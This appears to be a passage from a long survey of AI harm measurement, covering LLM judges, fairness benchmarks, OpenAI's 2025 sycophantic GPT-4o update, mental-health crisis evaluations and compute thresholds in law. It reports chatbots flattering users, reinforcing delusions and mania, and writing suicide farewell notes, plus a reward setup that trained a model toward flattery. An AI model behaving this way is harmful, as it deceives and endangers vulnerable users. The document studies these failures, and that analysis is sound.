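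A bad harm definition is harder to notice than a small sample, because the procedure still produces a normal-looking percentage. Magooda and colleagues therefore recommend using defect rates for comparison, for example to see whether a change to a system reduced a known problem. This is sensible if the scoring model makes the same kinds of mistake on both versions of the system.

### How far to trust a model as a judge

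Scoring text with language models has since become common. In the position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) draw on other people's experiments to argue that researchers adopted these models as judges before checking them properly.

The usual way to check a model judge is to compare its scores with human scores. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that the human scores may come from vague instructions that each person understood differently. Disagreement between people about hate speech can also be informative. Model judges tend to agree with one another more than people do, so replacing people with models can make a measurement look more reliable while hiding a real dispute.

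Repeating the scoring has the same limitation. Magooda and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes scored the same conversation differently on different runs, so they ran it several times and took the most common answer. This makes the result steadier but doesn't correct mistakes that the model makes consistently, such as treating a reclaimed word as an insult.

Judges can also react to style instead of content. Chehbouni and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding an apology to unsafe text could lead a judge to call it harmless. In another, small changes to harmful answers led some safety judges to misclassify up to 100% of them. In a before-and-after comparison, a new version of a chatbot may therefore score as safer only because it apologises more. Judges also tend to favour text from models in their own family, so a company's model may grade the company's own products too generously.

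More recent results are mixed. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini as a judge to detect stereotypes in several writing tasks. Two authors labelled 150 of the same responses, and the judge agreed with each of them almost as well as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the judge applied the researchers' definition of a stereotype, but it doesn't show whether members of the stereotyped groups would accept that definition.

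In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge's labels matched people's labels on 86.4% of 7,838 samples of text from language models. Random labels in the same proportions would have matched about half the time. The judge labelled 748 harmless samples as hate and missed about 300 hateful ones. By my calculation from the published error rates, it labelled about 52% of the samples as hate, compared with about 46% for people.

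Magooda and colleagues advised treating the measured amount of harm as a lower bound, because missing a harm is probably worse than raising a false alarm. That may be a prudent way to act on a defect rate, but the measured rate can still exceed the true rate, as it would have with the Hatebench judge.

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) stresses checking LLM judges of replies to hate speech against human judgments for each model, prompting strategy, setting and quality being judged. A judge that did well on insults would need another check before being used on history lessons.

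### Why practitioners did not use the public tests

Researchers have published many tests for representational harm. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) studied whether these tests are useful to people who evaluate real products. Between June and August 2024 they interviewed 12 of them for an hour each. Half worked at large technology companies, and the others worked at AI start-ups, large companies in other industries and a nonprofit.

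The researchers sent cold emails to 73 people and interviewed one of them. They acknowledge that people who had struggled with public tests were probably more likely to take part. They kept interviewing until several interviews in a row had raised no new problems, so the study is a better guide to what the problems are than to how common they are.

All 12 said that problems had stopped them from using public tests, and no more than two of them had used any one of the tests. *Gaps Between Research and Practice*, an earlier version of the study, sorts the problems into four types.

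- **The tests themselves.** Eleven people doubted that tests measured what they claimed to, and 11 found them too general for their product. One had looked at a dataset for finding gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. Another needed workplace conversations, not general chat.
- **Working inside a company.** Data licences and security rules ruled out some tests, and some people had no time to look for others. One organisation wanted a short list of "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything," and it was unclear how to get that from a large benchmark.
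- **Language models.** Companies seldom disclose their training data, so a model may do well on a public test because it has already seen the questions. Six people were uncomfortable using public tests for this reason.
- **Representational harm.** Nine people said that measuring it took more or different information than measuring other harms, such as knowledge of the culture in question. Some had colleagues who thought that modern models were too unlikely to produce openly demeaning text for it to be worth measuring.

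Some people found a suitable public benchmark but used it only as inspiration for a new one inside the company. This was a reasonable way to avoid questions the model might have been trained on, but it also meant that outsiders could not check the test.

One interviewee described getting a score and then having to ask, "when will this number become problematic?" Product engineers ask responsible AI staff much the same question, and this interviewee, who had done the measuring, did not know either. Harvey and colleagues suggest that test designers publish typical scores for well-known datasets and explain what a score of 0.3 means compared with 0.8. That would help people interpret a score, but they would still have to decide how much harm to accept.

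Several interviewees gave low priority to harms they did not know how to fix. One explained, "You only have so many hours in a week." This makes sense for a busy team, but if every team does it, the harms that most need research will be measured the least.

Harvey and colleagues point out that blocklists, which automatically block certain words, can silence the people they are meant to protect because they also block reclaimed slurs.

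### When treating groups the same is the mistake

A common way to test for bias is to change the group named in a sentence and see whether the model's answer changes. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 were based on the idea that a fair model treats groups identically.

Differences between groups sometimes matter. American employers must generally make reasonable allowances for religious practice, so a shop that bans headwear may have to accept a job applicant's hijab but not a baseball cap. Wang and colleagues also argue that wrongly assuming a Muslim is a terrorist does more harm than wrongly assuming an atheist is one, because it reinforces an existing stereotype. If they are right, a scorer that rates both statements as equally severe is wrong.

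They built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the other half. Four descriptive benchmarks, whose answers depend on facts or law, cover religion in different countries, who works in which occupations, discrimination law, and asylum. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on a value the researchers state, and cover harmful assumptions, harmful phrases, affirmative action at work, and cultural appropriation.

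One pair of questions about cultural appropriation is set at a costume party with a cash prize. The first question is who should probably avoid wearing a war bonnet, and the options are a Lakota tribal member, a white American, or neither. The expected answer is the white American, because this benchmark is based on the value that people should not profit from a less powerful group's culture at that group's expense. The second question is who should avoid wearing a tiara, and the expected answer is neither. A model that always answers "neither" or always picks the white American gets only one of the two questions right.

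Two metrics track these errors. $A$ counts the questions on which the model picks the right group, out of the 1,000 where a difference matters. $W$ counts the questions on which the model wrongly picks one group, out of the 1,000 where a difference does not matter.

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{1000} \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A+W}$$

A model with $A = 600$ and $W = 200$ scores 0.60 on the first metric and 0.75 on the second. A model that always distinguishes between groups, and picks the correct group whenever a correct one exists, scores 1.00 and 0.50. A model that always treats groups the same scores 0 on the first metric and has no score on the second, because the formula divides zero by zero.

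Wang and colleagues tested ten models from five families in late 2024. Two, Google's Gemma 2 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, looked almost perfectly fair on older tests, with scores of at least 0.95, but seldom reached 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to distinguish between groups where they should not.

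The low scores may partly reflect how the researchers asked the questions. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including the much newer GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four normative benchmarks. One of the five methods they compared had each model decide whether the situation called for equal or different treatment before answering. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. They suspect that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler.

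Prompt wording can change a model's fairness score a great deal. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026), Gemma 2 9B's difference awareness score on the affirmative action questions ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 across 22 combinations of prompts. A company could publish almost any score in that range by choosing different prompts, without changing the model.

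People can also dispute the normative answers. Someone who opposes affirmative action could consider a low score on those questions good. Wang and colleagues accept this, and want people to choose benchmarks that suit their purpose and values. Their approach at least makes the value behind each answer explicit. A test that rewards identical treatment also relies on a value judgement, but one that is easier to overlook.

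### What a provider can test without knowing the use

Choosing suitable benchmarks requires knowing what a system is for, and a company that sells a general-purpose model often doesn't know. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, ask what regulators can reasonably require in that situation.

It may not be enough for regulators to tell a company to remove bias from its language model. Language models can help people study the history of discrimination by searching old property deeds for racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a home. Training a model to avoid racist language improves its score on a test of hateful text, but the model may then be unable to do this work.

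Raman and colleagues instead divide the duties between providers, who make a model available to others, and deployers, who build it into a product or use it in their own organisation. For example, Meta is a provider when it releases its Llama models, and the payments company Klarna is a deployer when it builds a customer assistant on OpenAI's models.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| What to disclose | Who is using the model, and in which fields | What the system is for, which social groups its users belong to, and how it personalises answers |
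| What to study or test | How training choices affect later bias, and how well safeguards hold up | How the system treats people in its actual use |
| What to fix | Glaring problems, such as training data in which every depiction of a group is offensive | Problems that testing and users' reports reveal |

They want deployers to combine different kinds of test, because each kind misses some problems. A benchmark can find problems before release, but its designers have to guess how people will use the system. User reports come from real use, but they rarely mention erasure because it is easy to miss. A search through ordinary conversations is more likely to find it. Outside testers may raise problems that a company would prefer to ignore, although they usually have less access to the system.

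Raman and colleagues specify what companies should disclose and examine, rather than setting a pass mark such as requiring one group's selection rate to be at least 80% of another's. They say they cannot set such outcomes for a technology with so many unknown uses. Their approach fits the problem better than a universal threshold, but it risks letting companies publish a bad result and carry on as before, as employers could under New York's hiring law. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that transparency does not guarantee accountability. They also recommend collecting as little data as possible on users' social groups and restricting access to it, because collecting it can endanger some users, such as non-citizens.

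Some providers have a better excuse than others for not knowing how their models are used. A company that releases a model for anyone to download may know little about its use, while one that runs the model on its own servers can learn much more. Raman and colleagues mention that OpenAI has used internal data to study how its chatbot responds to users of different backgrounds. A company that offers its own chatbot is both provider and deployer, and should have both sets of duties.

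### Defining unfairness for each use

A deployer who knows the use still needs a definition of unfairness to test against. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, propose building one from three choices. The deployer decides which harm or benefit matters, which characteristics should make no difference to it (morally arbitrary factors), and which can justify a difference (morally decisive factors). A system offers fair equality of chances if

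$$F(b \mid s, d) = F(b \mid s', d)$$

for every pair of groups $s$ and $s'$ and every level $d$ of the morally decisive factors. Here $F$ is the distribution of the harm or benefit $b$. In words, people who are alike in the respects that matter should face the same chances, whichever group they belong to.

Suppose that a company's help chatbot gives useless answers to 2% of simple questions and 10% of complicated ones, whoever asks. Native English speakers ask simple questions 80% of the time, and other users 40% of the time. The overall rates of useless answers are then

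$$\text{native speakers: } 0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 3.6\%$$

$$\text{other users: } 0.4 \times 2\% + 0.6 \times 10\% = 6.8\%$$

If the difficulty of a question is a morally decisive factor, the chatbot is fair by this definition, despite the gap. But perhaps other users ask harder questions because the company's help pages, which answer the easy ones, are only in English. Then difficulty partly reflects language, and the company has a weaker case for using it to justify the gap. Truong and colleagues raise the same worry about paid subscriptions, which can shut out poorer users even though they seem like a fair reason for better service. People can use their formula to identify exactly what they disagree about in such cases, though not to settle the disagreement.

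They apply the idea to three published measures of stereotyping. One counts words that set descriptions of a marginalised group apart from those of a dominant group. Another changes a detail in a prompt, such as someone's occupation, and compares how positive the resulting texts are. The third looks up words in a list that psychologists have scored for emotion. None of the three takes any morally decisive factor into account. If a model writes about an exhausted janitor and a relaxed office worker, the difference can count as bias even if it reflects their actual working conditions. Patronising praise can pass a test that only checks whether the words are positive.

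Unlike Raman and colleagues, they want thresholds, but they want people to set them separately for each use. They suggest that a 1% rate of offensive output might be acceptable for a general assistant but could be too high for a mental health service. They want the affected communities to help make these decisions, and recognise that members of a community may disagree. They also exclude some uses from this kind of testing. For example, they consider it unethical to use a system to make sexually explicit images of individuals, so whether the system treats every group equally would be irrelevant.

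## The ChatGPT update that passed its tests and flattered users

A chatbot can treat every group alike and still do harm by agreeing too readily with its users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users immediately complained that it flattered them. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". On 28 April OpenAI began to withdraw the update. It had done well in the company's tests, although some staff who tried it before launch had felt something was wrong.

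Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. Flattery is its mildest form. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), acknowledges that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions.

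### How OpenAI reviewed the update

OpenAI put each new version of the model through four main kinds of check.

1. **Offline evaluations.** The model answers prepared sets of questions, with no real users involved. These covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model.
2. **Expert testing.** Experienced staff spend time talking to the model and judge whether it behaves as the company's written principles, the Model Spec, say it should. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks". They exist to catch problems that the automated tests miss.
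3. **Safety evaluations.** A model has to meet a set standard before launch. These tests mostly concerned users with bad intentions, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but mainly to track progress, not to stop launches.
4. **A/B tests.** Among a small number of users, the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer when they see both, and how they use the product.

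The offline results for the April update generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as people's emotional reliance on the chatbot, but did not yet use that research in launch decisions.

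Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of what it described as subjective flags. It launched the update because users had responded well, and a week later it said this was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

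The vibe check was the only stage of the review that picked up the problem. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, saw the reliance on vibe checks as more evidence that the whole AI industry runs on "vibes". His complaint is fair in that outsiders can check little of this testing.

### How good changes can combine badly

After its initial training, a chatbot model goes through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, software rates them using several reward signals, and the training process makes highly rated answers more likely. One signal might reflect whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on the weight given to each signal.

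The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to the chatbot's memory of past conversations and to its training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal rates a frank answer 3 points higher than a flattering one. One change shifts the total 2 points towards flattery, and another shifts it 1.5 points. The flattering answer's lead over the frank one is then

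$$\text{first change only: } -3 + 2 = -1$$

$$\text{second change only: } -3 + 1.5 = -1.5$$

$$\text{both changes: } -3 + 2 + 1.5 = +0.5$$

With either change alone, the frank answer still gets the higher rating, and the change may bring a real improvement elsewhere. With both changes, the flattering answer gets the higher rating, so training pushes the model towards flattery. A team that tested each change separately would see nothing wrong if it checked only which answer rated higher, but it would see the frank answer's lead shrink each time if it measured the gap.

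This does not fully explain the launch, because OpenAI also tested the combined model. But the A/B test relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether it earns them by being useful or by being agreeable. User ratings are worth collecting, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they became much less useful for checking the model once OpenAI had also used them to train it.

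### What staff told The New York Times

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. It broadly matches OpenAI's account but goes further on several points. Staff called the April version HH and the March version that replaced it GG.

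| | OpenAI's account, May 2025 | The New York Times, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Why HH did well in the A/B test | Users seemed to like it | Users also came back to it daily more often, according to four employees |
| What the testers noticed | It felt slightly off, and some were concerned about tone and style | It was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly |
| Whether anyone named sycophancy | Hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it | Staff created a channel on Slack, the messaging service, to discuss it, according to three employees |
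| What went wrong in training | Several changes may have combined | Staff had given too much weight to conversations that users liked |
| What OpenAI restored | A version with more balanced responses | A version that was also sycophantic |

The most important disagreement is about how specific the testers' concern was. It is easier to understand why managers trusted the numbers if the testers had only a vague sense of unease. But if the testers had identified sycophancy, managers overruled a specific warning about behavior the company's own principles discouraged. OpenAI had an interest in describing the warning as vague, while the employees spoke months later, when they knew how the launch had turned out. Both accounts agree that the testers raised a concern and that managers gave more weight to the metrics.

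OpenAI says only that its A/B tests include "usage patterns". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company, much like the North Star metrics at other technology firms. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people come back to ChatGPT because it is useful. That is plausible for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but less so for someone who has started confiding in the chatbot.

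OpenAI already had some reason to doubt that a rise in use meant users were doing well. In the autumn of 2024, its researchers and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or lonely and distressed people may use chatbots more. Either way, a rise in daily use could include many people who are doing badly.

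Averages also hide rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If 10,000 people tried an old version of the model and another 10,000 tried a new one, about seven people in the first group would show such signs. Even if the new version doubled that number to 14, chance alone would produce an increase at least that large about 9% of the time. Fourteen people would barely change the average rating, and some of them might be giving the chatbot a thumbs-up. OpenAI was also not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

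It is also unclear whether HH's average ratings ever fell. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH, and OpenAI says it monitored early usage and feedback, but neither account reports a drop in the average. The users who complained may have been quite different from those who liked the model in the A/B test.

The rollback to GG did not end the problem. OpenAI did not go back any further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available to everyone for only a few days, so it is unlikely to account for most of these cases.

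### The promise to block launches

OpenAI's most important promise after the rollback was that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like ...". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to expert testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

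OpenAI does not appear to have publicly described any launch it has since blocked on qualitative grounds. This is weak evidence that it has broken the promise, because companies rarely announce products they decided not to release. But it means outsiders cannot tell whether the promise has made a difference. OpenAI could make this easier to check by publishing how often testers objected to a new version and how it responded.

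Those figures would also help OpenAI decide how much to trust its testers. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 new versions have a serious problem, and that testers object to eight of those 10 but also to 18 of the 90 good ones. Only eight of their 26 objections, or 31%, would be justified. If OpenAI acted on all of them, it would delay 18 good versions to stop eight bad ones. That would still be worthwhile if a bad launch does more than 2.25 times (18 divided by 8) as much damage as an unnecessary delay, which seems very likely for a product that hundreds of millions of people use, many of them for personal advice.

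The commercial pressure to launch remains. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, according to four employees. He told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The company can still block a bad launch while pursuing that goal, but its promise to listen to testers had no similar target or deadline.

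There is much better evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to add tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that October, introduced test results for emotional reliance and mental health. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to update its default model, and reported that responses falling short of the behaviour it wanted had become 65% to 80% less common. These reductions are relative, so a fall from 10% to 3% and a fall from 1% to 0.3% both count as 70%, although the first leaves ten times as many bad responses. OpenAI also cautions that the error rates in its tests do not represent ordinary use, because it deliberately made the tests too hard for models to score nearly perfectly.

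### Transluce's simulated users

When a company tests its own models, outsiders have to rely on its definitions. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, published an independent evaluation on 31 August 2026. It covered 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026 by eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Transluce wrote profiles of 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them designed as difficult cases. Software played these users in more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each. Automated judges scored the models on 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Clinicians understand well how half of these behaviours affect people in crisis, while the other half are more exploratory.

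Unlike an A/B test, this design does not expose real people in crisis to a model that might harm them. It also lets the same simulated user talk to every model, so differences between users cannot explain differences in the results. To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic looked for patterns in their own users' conversations and gave Transluce anonymised descriptions of those patterns. Transluce also had people label some of the data to check the simulated users and the judges.

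In Transluce's simulated conversations, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania 69% to 82% of the time, while the newest models did so about 2% to 36% of the time. Transluce also found that newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they more often helped people connect with human support. Just after the rollback, experts had told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy had no easy fix and that fully dealing with it would require substantial changes to how companies train models. Transluce's figures suggest that developers have since made a good deal of progress, though some much more than others.

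These percentages do not show how often the models do this to real users, most of whom are not in crisis. Transluce also had to test the older models through the developer interface, because they are no longer available in the companies' chatbot apps, which may have had extra safeguards. Among the models it could test both ways, Transluce found that the app was not generally safer, except that it showed banners with links to help.

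### Where good and bad answers are harder to define

Many of the remaining problems arise when a model treats a person's situation as a practical task. Newer models still help with creative writing about suicide even when details in the conversation suggest that the user may be writing about themselves. Some help write farewell notes to relatives. Axios' *Study* (2026) quotes Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, as saying models "aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task".

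Transluce also found that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same answer. A model may urge someone to seek support and then write the farewell note anyway. A test that checked only for a crisis hotline would pass this answer, while one that checked only for harmful material would fail it. Scoring each behaviour separately at least shows both, and makes it harder for a developer to improve its results just by adding a hotline number to every answer.

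Other research has found the opposite fault. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported in October that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to direct people to sources of help. Warning signs can also be indirect. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for help planning a diet of 500 calories a day. An agreeable model may treat this as an ordinary task and carry it out.

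*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) found that short tests can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is in long conversations. Some models became more dangerous as a conversation with a deluded user went on, because they adopted the user's worldview. Safer models often used the relationship they had built with the user to make an intervention easier to accept, for example by taking responsibility for their earlier mistakes.

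One way to include this history is to start from real conversations that went wrong. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used transcripts from 18 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers gave each model part of a transcript, ending with one of the user's messages, and asked it to write the next reply. They returned to the original transcript for the next test, so every model faced the same history. The test included 589 conversation histories, with 12,591 messages in total.

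Every model Moore and colleagues tested showed less delusional, sycophantic and harmful behaviour than the chatbots in the original transcripts, even GPT-4o, which had produced most of those transcripts. This is partly because the researchers had chosen conversations that went badly, and a model retested on its worst responses will usually do better. The original chatbots may also have had instructions or memories of earlier conversations that the test left out. The researchers therefore warn that their results may understate the problem in real products, and that a good score does not show that a model is clinically safe.

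### Criteria written by clinicians

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) criticises most earlier mental health evaluations for concentrating on emergencies and measuring success with "broad, predefined criteria". It presents a benchmark that covers a wider range of conversations, including everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. OpenAI developed the benchmark with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and released it openly in September 2026.

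DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a Chinese news item that the site labels as machine-generated, reports that the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria, or a little over four per conversation if each criterion belongs to only one. Criteria written for particular conversations can make finer distinctions than a single rule applied to all of them. For example, clinicians might want a model to ask a frightened teenager whether they are safe right now, but find the same question intrusive when a user only wants to know how to support a bereaved colleague.

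Weights let experts count one serious failure more heavily than several minor merits, but the choice of weights can change which model looks best. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues combined 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks and tested ten models. The rankings shifted with the weights, the benchmark and the age of the simulated user. The models also differed much more in how well they avoided undesirable behaviour (a spread of 38.6 percentage points) than in how often they did something desirable (15.9 points), so an average that gave most weight to helpfulness would make them look more alike than they are.

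MentalHealthBench is still a fixed test whose designers decided in advance what a good answer would contain, but clinicians made those decisions separately for each conversation. OpenAI has an interest in how its own models score, so it helps that the company published the benchmark, because other people can run it and object to particular criteria.

### Untested or unnoticed

There is good evidence that OpenAI could have measured the harm in the April episode but failed to do so. A researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own.

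The test would not have had to be large either. If a model reinforces delusions in 70% of conversations with simulated users, which is near the bottom of Transluce's range for the older models, it would do so about 14 times in 20 conversations. A model with a rate of 36%, like the worst of the newest ones, would reach 14 in only about one in 500 tests of that size. Transluce did not test the withdrawn update as ChatGPT users experienced it, and reinforcing delusions is not the same as flattery, but a simple test can detect a fault this common.

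A test alone might still not have stopped the launch. Companies often compare a new version with the one it replaces, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, so HH might have looked only somewhat worse. Someone would have had to decide that the existing product was already unacceptable, and the company had little reason to think so from its usage figures.

The other view, that people have to notice a harm before anyone can write a test for it, is plainly right about how tests originate. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, asked its technology about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbingly detailed guidance. She later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Transluce identified creative writing about suicide as a grey area only during its evaluation.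 During the same research, a friend showed Schwettmann suicide fiction that Anthropic's Claude had been writing for them, including a prediction of how Schwettmann might react.

But this view is weaker as an explanation of the April launch. People had noticed sycophancy years earlier, and some testers had noticed something wrong with this model. OpenAI describes its choice as whether to withhold the update. It could also have waited a few days, asked the testers to collect the replies that bothered them, and counted how often the old and new versions produced similar ones. That would have given the testers a number to weigh against the A/B results.

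That approach works less well for the grey areas, because people do not yet agree on what to count. A novelist and someone planning suicide may ask for the same scene in nearly the same words. A model that refuses both fails the novelist, and may also drive away a person who was using fiction to talk about their own distress. Clinicians and writers would first have to work out what a good reply looks like, and they may reasonably want different replies.

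## Numeric limits meant to contain misuse

Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers and someone hired to protect them may both ask a chatbot to write a program that exploits a known flaw in the hospital's server software. The attacker runs the program to steal patients' records, while the defender uses it to find and repair the machines that still have the flaw. The chatbot gives both the same answer, so even a complete record of its answers would not show how often it had contributed to a break-in.

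If $A$ attackers and $D$ defenders send that request, the share of answers that go to attackers is

$$\frac{A}{A + D}$$

Both numbers depend on who can use the model, so neither is a property of the model itself. The damage also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the hospital has installed its updates and whether the attacker could have found a similar program elsewhere. Tests of a model can at best indicate how much it could help an attacker. Governments and companies have tried to limit that help using general measures of how powerful a model is and scores on dangerous tasks such as hacking.

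### Compute thresholds in European and Californian law

The general measure in both laws is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A common estimate is

$$\text{compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

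The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses compute to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception.

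California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$ operations, and counts later stages of training as well as the first. Developers that release a model above the threshold must publish a report on it, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons. The 200-billion-parameter model above would fall under the European rule but not the Californian one.

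Compute is a useful trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and a small company can tell at once that the rules do not apply to it. Under both laws, crossing the threshold mainly leads to testing and reporting, and is not treated as proof of danger. Such a crude measure could not justify much more. The greater problem is that the threshold misses capable models trained with less compute.

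According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Some of these models had advanced the state of the art. The largest models may have used more, and a company that has trained even one model above that threshold remains subject to SB 53. But it must publish reports only on new models that exceed the threshold.

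According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of $10^{26}$ training operations alone could miss capable models, and that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules. He attributed much of the recent progress to better training methods. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a model that needs $10^{26}$ operations today will need about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ in two years, so a fixed threshold becomes more lenient over time.

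Anthropic called $10^{26}$ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended $10^{25}$. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, and this makes the recommendation easier to trust. But at the rate in the example, cutting the threshold to a tenth would gain only about two years.

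The disclosure is also a problem for proposed international agreements to monitor large computing centres. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the Anthropic figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. If that much computing is enough for a leading model, smaller, unmonitored centres may soon be able to train dangerous models.

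The EU law partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, its test results, how independently it can act, which tools it can use and how many people and businesses use it. The Commission can also change the threshold itself. Officials can therefore use the threshold to classify the obvious cases with little effort, and use their judgement for the rest.

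That judgement depends on officials hearing about a model in time, and a developer below the threshold has less reason to contact them. SB 53 gives no official an equivalent power. It directs a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but legislators would have to adopt them.

### Perplexity as a limit on development

OpenAI has proposed measuring what training achieves instead of how much computing it uses. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity. On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on successive limits to how capable their models may become, and suggested perplexity as the measure. Their main concern was that people might lose control of AI, but a limit on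 general ability would also restrict what a model could do for an attacker.

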